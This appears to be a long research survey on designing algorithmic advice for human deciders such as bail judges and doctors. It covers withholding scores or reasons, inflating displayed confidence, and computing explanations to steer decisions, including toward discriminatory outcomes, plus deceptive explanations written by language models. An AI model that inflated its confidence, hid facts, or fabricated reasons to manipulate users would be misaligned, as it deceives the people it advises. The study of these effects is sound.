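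A designer who responded to the average result by making judges follow the algorithm more often would also suppress overrides by the better group of judges, whose misconduct rates were about 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. The method of raising acceptance also matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra detentions had little visible benefit.

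### A recommendation that is costly to reject

Judges who follow advice more closely before an election may be protecting themselves from blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this motive in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. If a judge releases someone against a detention recommendation and that person then commits a crime, she has to explain why she ignored the warning. The recommendation becomes a default that is risky for her to depart from, in addition to any information it carries.

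Let *c* be the loss from detaining someone who would have behaved and *k* the loss from releasing someone who then misbehaves. A judge who minimizes expected loss releases a defendant when his probability of misconduct is at most *c*/(*c* + *k*). After a detention recommendation, she also faces a personal penalty *b* if she releases him and he misbehaves, so her threshold falls to *c*/(*c* + *k* + *b*). If *c* and *k* are both 1 and *b* is 2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. A judge who detains someone against a release recommendation could face a similar penalty, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be smaller, because nobody observes how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

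They prove that a larger personal cost makes the judge follow recommendations more often and never improves the decisions by the designer's standard. In some settings, every recommendation rule leads to worse decisions than no advice. Without the personal cost, a recommendation that the judge interprets correctly cannot make her decisions worse on average.

There is some evidence that recommendations have this separate effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this increase to judges facing less liability for mistakes. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reports that adding recommendations changed bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.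 New information about the defendants therefore cannot explain the change.

### Why a designer might withhold some scores

Suppose an algorithm sorts 300 defendants into three groups of 100, whose chances of misconduct are 15%, 55% and 85%. The judge also forms an impression from facts the algorithm lacks, and it is favourable for half of each group. The two sources together give these probabilities of misconduct:

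| Judge's impression | Low group | Middle group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 95% |

The designer considers it equally bad to release a defendant who misbehaves and to detain one who would have behaved. The judge agrees, but she treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain, which lowers her threshold for detaining someone to 25%. The next table shows the expected number of each error.

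| What the designer shows | Low group | Middle group | High group | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 40 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| All scores | 15 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Only low and high scores | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |

Without scores, the judge releases everyone who makes a favourable impression and detains the rest. Showing her every score corrects many mistakes in the low and high groups, but in the middle group she now detains all 100 people, including the 50 whose real risk is 35%. Hiding the middle scores lets her release those 50 again. This works only if nobody blames her for ignoring a score she never saw.

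A score near the threshold gives the judge little information about which decision is better, but the judge can still face the full penalty for disagreeing with it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can therefore gain by hiding scores in a narrow band around the threshold. They also prove that if the algorithm can give a neutral answer that carries no penalty, some policy does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. In the example, the judge alone would make 110 errors and the algorithm alone would make 75.

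Economists would call the designer a *principal* and the judge a misaligned *agent*, because her fear of blame gives her a different objective from his. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the selective silence as an adaptation of the persuasion game. The designer leaves the scores unaltered and offsets her fear by choosing what to show. In their model, if he has to recommend either release or detention in every case, he generally does best by recommending detention less often than he would to a judge without that fear.

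### Classifying people by how they respond

The example requires the designer to know why the judge follows too much advice. In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess assume no particular reason. They consider what the decider would do in each case if the algorithm recommended an action, recommended against it, or made no recommendation. They assume only that a recommendation never pushes her away from the action it favours.

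For a bail judge, that leaves four possibilities in any given case:

| Her decision without advice | If advice to the contrary would change it | If it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Releases unless the algorithm recommends detention | Releases regardless |
| Detain | Detains unless the algorithm recommends release | Detains regardless |

A recommendation changes the outcome only if it contradicts what the judge would have decided alone and she follows it. The designer of a risk score should therefore concentrate on cases where the judge would make a mistake alone but would accept a correction. To find them, the designer has to study judges' mistakes as well as defendants' outcomes. This way of sorting cases fails for a judge who sometimes releases people because the algorithm recommended detention.

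Nobody can observe all three responses to the same case, so the designer has to randomize recommendations or make assumptions about compliance. McLaughlin and Spiess compared such assumptions in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was based on the assumption that people follow advice only when uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

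This result is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues in which people with an algorithm's help outperformed both unassisted people and the algorithm in only 16 of 53 articles. But the hiring decisions were hypothetical, so participants had less reason than a judge to fear blame for a mistake.

### Recommendations without reasons

A designer can also show less by leaving out the reasons for a recommendation. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of disagreement between an adviser and a decider. The adviser may have noticed a fact that the decider overlooked, such as an old arrest in a long file, or it may weigh the same facts differently. In the paper's model, neither of them ever sees a fact that isn't there, so the decider always changes her mind when the adviser points out an overlooked fact that she considers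 decisive. She accepts a different weighing only if she is unsure enough of her own.

Without the adviser's reasons, the judge can't tell whether they disagree over an overlooked fact or over how to weigh the facts. Suppose the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, and the adviser is right in 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If it gives reasons, she accepts its recommendations in the first kind, rejects them in the second, and is right 70% of the time. If it gives none, each recommendation has a 60% chance of being right as far as she can tell, so she accepts them all. Withholding reasons therefore raises her acceptance rate in these disagreements from 50% to 100% and lowers her accuracy from 70% to 60%.

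Li and colleagues show that the effect is larger for inattentive people, who have more reason to think they missed something. It can reverse for people who are very confident in how they weigh the facts, since they may reject an unexplained recommendation even when the explanation would have revealed a fact they overlooked. It also reverses if people and advisers tend to see nonexistent facts rather than miss real ones.

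A designer who cares about accuracy would therefore normally give the reasons. Li and colleagues find an exception when the people deciding care more about looking competent than about being right. When the adviser gives reasons, skilled people may trust their own weighing of them over the adviser's and reject its advice, so less skilled people reject it too to look skilled. If the adviser gives no reasons, even skilled people may accept its recommendation in case they missed something. Accepting advice then no longer makes a person look less able, so less skilled people can follow advice that is better than their own judgment.

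This decider follows advice too rarely, while McLaughlin and Spiess's judge follows it too often. Removing the reasons could make over-reliance worse, so the designer needs to know whether blame or reputation has the stronger effect in a particular court.

### Choosing facts for someone who learns

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) considers an algorithm that chooses which facts a person uses for a prediction. In its example, a doctor can use up to three tests to estimate a patient's risk. The correct weights on the results are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. She badly overrates the first test, which is also the most informative.

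Her expected squared error includes the square of the gap between her weight and the correct one for each test she uses, and the square of the correct weight for each test she doesn't use. Her error is therefore 0.14 with no tests, 0.2525 with all three, and 0.0925 with only the second and third. If she makes one prediction, the algorithm should withhold the first test, even though it is the best one.

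If she makes many decisions, withholding the first test prevents her from learning how to read it. Suppose she learns the correct weight of a test after using it once. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. With only the second and third tests, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. Over three patients, her total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with only two, so showing her all three is better if she sees three or more patients.

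Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can always do best by choosing one set of facts and never changing it. It should choose more informative facts when the designer gives more weight to later decisions or when the person learns more efficiently. The main results assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of independent facts, that the person eventually learns the correct weights of the facts she uses, and that the algorithm knows both the correct weights and the ones she currently uses. The researchers add that, in their model, simplifying a problem for someone is not formally different from manipulating her, because the algorithm gives her less informative facts in both cases.

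### Advice that replaces evidence

Accurate advice can also lower the quality of decisions by making further checks seem less worthwhile. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is equally likely to behave or misbehave. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can check records that settle the question, but the effort lowers her payoff by 0.3. Without advice, she checks and is always right. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, checking would gain her only 0.2, so she follows its advice without checking. Her payoff after effort rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but her accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and the mistakes harm defendants and the public.

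Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, examine when this can happen to a rational decision-maker who interprets advice correctly. They assume she can gather any kind and amount of evidence, and that the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the evidence removes. If the truth can take only two forms, advice then never lowers the average quality of her final decisions. This result doesn't apply to the judge in the example, because her check takes the same effort however sure she already is.

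With three possible states, advice can do harm even under the flexible cost. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot, helps low-risk patients a little, and harms a third group. Advice can leave a doctor confident enough to stop ordering tests that would have improved her choice. With four states, it can also draw her attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. Whenever some advice is harmful, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them, so a small improvement to an adviser can make the final decisions worse.

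Li and colleagues show that a decider who cannot see the adviser's reasons may instead gather more evidence, because she has no other way to resolve a disagreement.

### If the designer misjudges the decider

Most of these designs depend on an estimate of the decider's mistakes. In the bail example, hiding the middle scores reduced errors in that group from 45 to 30 because the judge's impressions were informative. Suppose another judge's impressions are uninformative but she trusts them just as much. With the scores hidden, she releases the half who impress her and makes 50 errors, compared with 45 if she had seen the scores and detained everyone.

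Hiding the middle scores therefore prevents 15 errors for each group of 100 before a skilled judge and adds 5 for each group before an unskilled one. It reduces total errors if more than a quarter of judges are skilled. If only 10% are, the designer should show the scores, although the skilled judges then make more errors. The bail study's 10% doesn't establish whether a real court should see the scores, because it measures performance across all of a judge's cases, and her skill may differ in the borderline ones.

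The two mistakes also harm different people. A skilled judge who sees the middle scores detains all 100 defendants, 45 of whom would have behaved. Without the scores, she would have wrongly detained only about 12. An unskilled judge who doesn't see the scores releases 50 people, about 27 of whom misbehave, harming victims and the courts. Courts can record the misconduct of released defendants, but not the good behaviour that jailed defendants would have shown. A designer who learns only from recorded misconduct will therefore see the harm done when judges accept detention advice too rarely more clearly than the harm done when they accept it too often.

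The doctor in Noti and colleagues' example may be unable to correct a designer's mistake. Suppose she already reads the first test correctly, but the algorithm gives little weight to later patients and is designed on the assumption that she overrates the test. It will keep withholding the test from her, because teaching her doesn't seem worth the early errors. Her error for the first patient is 0.0925, when it could have been 0.0025 with all three tests. Because she never uses the test, her predictions give the designer no evidence that she understands it. Noti and colleagues find that the algorithm can tolerate larger errors in its assumptions when the facts it could show differ more in usefulness.

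A designer can also misjudge what the decider infers from the facts an algorithm leaves out. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a sophisticated decider, who considers why the algorithm showed certain facts, with a naive one, who considers only the facts themselves. For example, an algorithm could show a low-risk defendant's address and a high-risk defendant's age. A sophisticated judge who knows this rule can tell the risk from which fact appears, while a naive judge learns only an address or an age. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for sophisticated deciders can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones.

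Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive deciders, partly because the best policy for sophisticated ones can be too hard to compute. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, a simple algorithm chose up to ten characteristics to highlight for each home. This produced smaller errors than showing all 43, because some of the extra characteristics were more misleading than helpful. In their model, sophisticated deciders do at least as well under a policy designed for naive deciders as the naive deciders do, though a different policy could be much better for them.

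## Confidence scores altered to make people decide better

A designer who knows how people respond to advice can also build that response into the adviser's training. Bansal and colleagues argue that the most accurate classifier is not always the best teammate. The decider in their model accepts a recommendation only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose she is right with probability *a* on her own, a correct decision scores 1, a mistake subtracts *β*, and the effort of solving a case herself subtracts *λ*. The threshold is then *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, it is 75% for a decider who is always right, the figure given earlier, and 55% for one who is right 80% of the time.

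On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier trained for the team's utility was less accurate below the threshold. It was right 69% of the time instead of 86%, yet the utility of the simulated decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On a credit-risk dataset, training produced a classifier that was always uncertain, which left every case to the decider.

The training score also rewards exaggeration. With *β* = 1, an accepted case scores twice the probability the classifier gave to the true answer, minus 1. If the classifier's recommendation is right 80% of the time and it states 80%, it scores 0.6 when right and −0.6 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it scores 1 or −1, an average of 0.6. The decider accepts in both cases, so her decisions are no better. By this arithmetic, the score favours stating 100%, although Bansal and colleagues say it encourages calibrated confidence.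 This incentive to exaggerate may be one reason the training score often rose while the utility of the simulated decisions fell.

The researchers did not test people, and they assumed in their model that the decider takes stated confidence at face value. They warn in their ethical statement that such trust can be dangerous in practice, because a confident system may still fail in unexpected ways.

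### Predicting how people respond

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used a model of the decider fitted to real behaviour instead of an assumed one. They recruited between 49 and 79 US residents for each of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and judging a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale between the answers to show their choice and their confidence. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again.

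The researchers produced the advice by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, not by using an AI model, so it was less confident on harder questions. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. Participants knew its overall accuracy but received no feedback on individual questions.

People changed their response about half the time, so the researchers built a behaviour model with two stages. The first predicts whether a person moves the pointer, and the second predicts how far. Both stages are small neural networks that use the person's first answer, the advice, and traits such as age and education.

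The model predicts that people's judgments shift most when advice is confidently wrong. Most people start with the right answer, so confident advice for the right answer usually agrees with them and changes less than confident advice for a wrong one. An adviser that sounds more confident therefore also does more damage when it is wrong, and whether the team gains depends on how often the advice is right.

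### Changing the displayed number

The researchers express the adviser's raw score *A* as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The sign of *A* shows which answer the adviser favours, and its size |*A*| shows how strongly. The altered display is

*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(*α*|*A*| + *β*))).

Here *β*, which earlier stood for the cost of a mistake, sets a minimum level of confidence, while *α* controls how quickly displayed confidence rises with the adviser's real confidence. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the display shows the original probability.

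The original display would show a raw score of 0.2 as 1/(1 + *e*^−0.2), or 55%. With *α* = *β* = 1, the altered strength is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the display shows 1/(1 + *e*^−1.2), or 77%. For a raw score of 2, the displayed confidence rises only from 88% to 95%, so weak advice gains the most. The alteration never changes which answer the adviser recommends, so a raw score of −0.2 becomes 77% confidence in the other answer.

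The researchers chose *α* and *β* by feeding the altered scores into the behaviour model and searching for the values that brought the model's predicted final answers closest to the truth. This optimised the adviser for the team's result, with no penalty for misstating its confidence. The fitted *β* was large, so the adviser presented even a slight preference as fairly confident advice.

This can help a decider who gives advice too little weight. Suppose she favours one answer and the adviser favours the other. She is 65% sure of hers, is right 65% of the time when she feels that sure, and switches only if the adviser's displayed confidence is at least 10 percentage points higher than her own. The next table assumes that *α* = *β* = 1, the two judgments are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

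| Adviser's real confidence | Displayed confidence | Chance she is right if she keeps her answer | Chance she is right if she switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 44% | 56% |
| 55% | 77% | 60% | 40% |

She would keep her answer in both cases if she saw the original numbers, but the altered numbers make her switch in both. The exaggeration corrects her stubbornness in the first case but misleads her in the second. Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe an ideal alteration that depends on the decider's first answer. It adds just enough confidence to make her switch when switching helps, and otherwise leaves the number alone. The version they tested instead applies the same curve to everyone.

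### Results of the altered advice

In simulations, the behaviour model predicted that altered advice would raise final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points if the advice was right 75% of the time, 1.9 points if it was right 79% of the time, and 3.1 points if it was right 85% of the time.

The researchers then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the altered advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the altered advice in nearly all tasks. The paper's most striking figure for this experiment, *p* = 3.84 × 10⁻⁶, comes from comparing answers before and after advice, so it is not evidence that the altered advice works better than the original.

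In a replication with UK participants, again 50 per task, altered advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings, 1.7 points on cities, and 5.2 points overall. In the combined US and UK data, the difference in accuracy between altered and original advice was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

The two UK tasks were also the ones where persuading people to accept the advice could raise accuracy the most. The advice was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, compared with 64% and 71% for people alone. By the simple formula for team accuracy, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds about a quarter of a point of accuracy on paintings, but less than a tenth on sarcasm or income, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people alone were right 73% and 70%, respectively.

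A smaller experiment with 100 people suggests that much of the gain on paintings came just from people accepting the advice more often. One group saw the same high confidence score on every question, so they couldn't use it to judge when to trust the advice. After adjusting for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in that group, compared with 28.5 points with the fitted curve and 19.0 points with the original numbers. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, so the small difference between the first two figures means little.

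Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that altering the AI's confidence, as they did in their experiments, can mislead the user. They warn that the method is not currently suitable for practical use, and say they aimed to show why designers should model people's behaviour. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time.

### Later tests of altered confidence

Later experiments used different tasks and altered the confidence scores differently, so they are not direct replications. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three choices for each. The adviser was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups.

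| Average displayed confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Exaggerating the adviser's confidence made people accept its advice more often but benefit from it less, because they adopted more of the wrong recommendations. Only 26% of those who saw the exaggerated scores recognized that they were too high. This result differs from that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, perhaps because this adviser was less accurate and nobody had fitted its displayed confidence to people's behaviour.

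*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) altered calibrated forecasts of rain and loan repayment to offset a known bias in how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If a displayed 90% feels like 80%, a designer who wants to convey 80% should display 90%. The paper used a standard formula for this distortion to calculate the altered forecasts.

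In experiments on rain (150 people) and loans (175 people), decisions followed the altered forecasts more closely than the calibrated ones. People's stated trust in the two kinds of forecast did not differ significantly, so asking users whether they trust an adviser may not reveal its influence. The researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions but did not report whether people made better decisions.

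### Choosing advice by its chance of acceptance

An adviser can also use a model of the user's behaviour without altering its confidence scores. Wolczynski and colleagues' system learns simple rules, each of which recommends an answer. The confidence displayed with a rule's advice is the share of past cases in which that rule was right. Before training the system, the designers observe how an expert responds to ordinary AI advice in a risk-free trial, and estimate how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her own judgement at each level of confidence.

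If all mistakes are equally costly, contrary advice is worth giving when

(chance she accepts) × (chance the advice is right − chance she is right) > cost of considering it.

When there are only two possible answers and the adviser disagrees with the person deciding, exactly one of them is right. If the adviser's rule is right in 80% of these disagreements and the person accepts its advice half the time, the gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 correct decisions per disagreement. If the rule is right in only 70% of them but the person accepts its advice 90% of the time, the gain is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. The adviser can therefore improve the person's decisions more by learning the less accurate rule.

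The displayed number accurately describes a rule, but it can still mislead. When several rules support the same answer, the adviser displays the highest confidence among them. If one rule has been right 90% of the time and another 70%, the decision-maker sees 90%, even if the advice is right less often in cases that fit both rules.

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) choose advice for its effect on whether people accept later advice. The decider in their model keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the adviser with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her when she is confident. Suppose that when she is unsure, she is right 60% of the time and the adviser 80%. If the adviser contradicts her in 20% of her confident cases, she follows it in 80% of her unsure cases and is right in 76% of all her unsure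 cases. If it always agrees with her when she is confident, she always follows it when she is unsure and is right in 80% of those cases.

The researchers therefore train one model to agree with people where people are confident and another to be right where people are unsure, and switch between the two. They tested this on an image task, simulating decisions from records of real people's accuracy and confidence. Team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard model trained for its own accuracy, even though each of the two models was less accurate than the standard one.

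In this design, the decider comes to rely on the adviser because it repeats her own opinions, which is no evidence that it is right in other cases. The adviser also stops warning her when she is confident but wrong. In the model, this causes no loss because she is assumed to ignore such warnings anyway.

### Changing the decider's confidence in herself

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how confident people are in their own judgment. In its experiment, 121 people in the UK read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. Each person made 20 predictions, and after each one saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The next table shows how often people accepted advice that contradicted them.

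| Confidence in own prediction | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28% | 21% |
| Low | 41% | 43% |

The researchers report that shaping self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. This figure is the relative difference between 28% and 41% in the first column, which measures how often people accepted right advice, not the accuracy of their final decisions. The experiment also did not test an intervention to shape confidence. People may have been less confident on harder questions, for example, and making them more confident might not make them respond like the people in the top row.

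To get the full benefit, the system would have to lower people's confidence in their own judgment when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong. A system that could tell these cases apart could correct its own predictions instead. The proposal is more realistic where designers know only that the AI does badly in a whole class of cases. Takayanagi and colleagues give the example of extreme market events, where an AI might be right 55% of the time and experts 65%. But the system could instead tell the experts how accurate the AI is in such events.

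The researchers suggest changing people's confidence by editing the tone of what they read. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than the neutral one. However, they measured confidence by how far a prediction was from the middle of a scale from "decrease" to "increase". So if a positive summary persuaded someone that the price would rise, it would also count as making her more confident.

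The table also casts doubt on the assumption Amin and colleagues make about confident people. In the table, confident people accepted 28% of the correct advice that contradicted them, so an adviser that always agreed with them would have left those mistakes uncorrected.

### Once people learn that the numbers are too high

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence. In the study, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were then immediately told whether it was. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

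In one group, the log-odds of every score were 1 higher than in the standard group, the same shift that *α* = *β* = 1 gives a positive raw score. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% in this group and from 62% to 86% in the standard group. People shown the raised scores believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the displayed confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that the AI is right:

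log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

After each answer, people adjust *b*, their baseline trust, and *w*, their sensitivity to the score. This rule has the same form as the alteration that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, so a decider can learn to undo the alteration exactly. With *b* = −1 and *w* = 1, she turns the displayed 77% back into 55%. She could not do this if the adviser displayed the same confidence on every question, because the scores would no longer differ between strong and weak advice.

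If the designer then refitted the behaviour model to people who discount the scores, the adviser would display even higher ones. People might discount those too, which would leave the adviser an ever narrower range of scores for distinguishing strong advice from weak.

People who discover the exaggeration may also distrust the adviser altogether. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the displayed confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those who saw exaggerated numbers recognized the exaggeration. They adopted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the collaboration's outcomes did not improve significantly. They also trusted the adviser's predictions less, although it was as accurate as before.

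Participants in the dots experiment could not reject the AI's answer and use their own judgment, which may be why they learned to correct its scores instead. The scores also separated right from wrong answers unusually well, and participants got feedback immediately. A bail judge never finds out how the defendants she jailed would have behaved, and participants in the original study of altered confidence received no feedback on their answers. People in such settings are unlikely to discover that a displayed 77% means 55%. Where feedback is available, a designer may not need to exaggerate, since people in the standard group also became much better at using accurate scores.

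## Explanations computed to steer the reader

Many advisers show reasons as well as a confidence score, and a designer can also tailor those reasons to how people behave. A common format is the *feature-contribution explanation*, which gives each fact about a case, or *feature*, a number for how strongly it pushed the AI model towards or away from its answer. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for producing these numbers. LIME makes small changes to a case, records the model's output for each changed version, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Suppose a model predicts high income with a probability of 30% on average and 65% for one woman. SHAP might attribute +25 points to her education, +20 to her occupation and −10 to her age. A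 decider who knows that her degree has nothing to do with her job could give the prediction less weight.

### Accurate rules that name the wrong facts

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that an explanation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still mislead people about the model. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail algorithm should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

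The researchers explained the classifier with sets of if-then rules that reproduced its predictions. They chose by hand which facts the rules had to include or leave out, and an algorithm found rules that met those requirements. Forty-one of the original students took part. Each saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

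| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier's predictions | Share who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading rules agree with the classifier because they replace race and gender with other facts in the data that correlate with them. Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. However, the students were asked about trusting a model in general and made no bail decisions.

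### Searching for the explanation that produces a decision

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, automated the choice of which explanation to show and measured its effect on people's decisions. The four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% on reoffending to 86% on toxicity.

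The researchers collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people, who saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation for every case. Some people saw LIME or SHAP contributions. Others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or enlarged some of the numbers, to find out how people react to a wider range of explanations. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the contributions. On new data, this behaviour model's accuracy ranged from 65% for decisions about biased texts to 79% for decisions about reoffending.

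To produce a new explanation, the researchers picked a target decision and searched for the contributions *e* that

minimize −log(predicted probability that the person makes the target decision, given *e*),

on the condition that the contributions add up to a number with the same sign as the AI's recommendation.

The search changes only the contributions and keeps the case, the recommendation and the behaviour model fixed. It starts from random numbers between −1 and 1 and adjusts them in small steps until the predicted probability of the target decision passes about 90%, or for at most 100 steps. The researchers ran the search five times for each case and averaged the results.

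For example, suppose the AI recommends "above $50,000" and the target decision is "below". Contributions of +0.6 for working hours and −0.5 for education add to +0.1, so together they support the recommendation. But if people in the training data tended to reject recommendations when education counted against the recommendation, the behaviour model will predict a rejection.

The search uses neither the AI model nor its real contributions. The finished numbers therefore contain no information about why the AI made its recommendation, and their only connection to it is the sign of their sum. Even that sign may be wrong, because the penalty for a wrong sign in the published formula jumps from 0 to 1, so a search that moves in small steps has no slope to follow towards the right one.

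### A discriminatory target and an accurate one

In one experiment, Li and Yin chose targets that discriminated between groups. They measured fairness by comparing participants' false positive and false negative rates for the two groups. In the income task, a false positive means judging a low earner to be a high earner, and a false negative is the reverse. The next table shows where the gap between groups was wider than with LIME or SHAP explanations.

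| Task | Target decisions | Gap that widened |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Men above $50,000, women below | False positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | Black defendants will reoffend, white defendants will not | False positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Biased text | Democratic-leaning texts are biased, Republican-leaning texts are not | False negatives (*p* < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | Texts aimed at white people are toxic, those aimed at Black people are not | False positives, marginally (*p* < 0.1) |

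The researchers used two measures on each of four tasks, which gave them eight chances to find an effect. They report three significant differences and one marginal one. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the manipulated explanations, and all groups saw the same AI predictions.

In the other experiment, the explanations were meant to steer people toward the decision most likely to be right. The researchers estimated that decision by statistically combining the AI's recommendation with people's unaided answers, and the combined estimate was generally more accurate than either. Team accuracy rose significantly on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. It did not change significantly on toxic text, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Li and Yin recruited the people for this experiment later and seem to have compared them with the earlier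 LIME and SHAP groups, so differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected the result, although the analysis adjusted for age, education and other traits.

Neither experiment had a group that saw purely random contributions, so some of the unfairness might come from losing the real explanations rather than from the search. The accuracy gains make it less likely that this loss accounts for all of the unfairness, because meaningless numbers would raise accuracy only if LIME and SHAP had been misleading people.

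As with the proposal to shape people's self-confidence, a designer who has a better answer could recommend it. Li and Yin's procedure instead shows people the worse recommendation and computes reasons that lead them to reject it.

### What the reader can notice

Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, clarity and agreement with their own reasoning. They also rated their satisfaction and their trust in the AI. The ratings of manipulated explanations did not differ significantly from those of LIME and SHAP in either experiment. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, since a person can doubt an explanation and still call it useful. But participants had little chance of detecting the change, because they never saw the real contributions for the same case.

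The same behaviour model and search procedure served both purposes, and only the target decision differed. A reader therefore cannot tell from an explanation, or from how helpful it seems, whether someone computed it to make her more accurate or more biased. Feedback may not help much. People can learn to discount confidence scores that are always too high, but these contributions change with every case, so no single correction works for all of them.

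Anyone who controls the display and has a few thousand records of how people responded to earlier advice could also use the procedure, even without access to the AI. Li and Yin therefore recommend securing such records.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can write fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people judged news headlines with an AI's help. Deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than either honest explanations or deceptive true-or-false labels without an explanation. The comparison with labels separates the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict.

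Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a language model justify right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Each of 205 participants saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and gave the main reason for each rating. When that reason was the explanation, as it was in about 65% of cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers, so the near-equality that the paper emphasizes holds only for ratings based mainly on the explanation.

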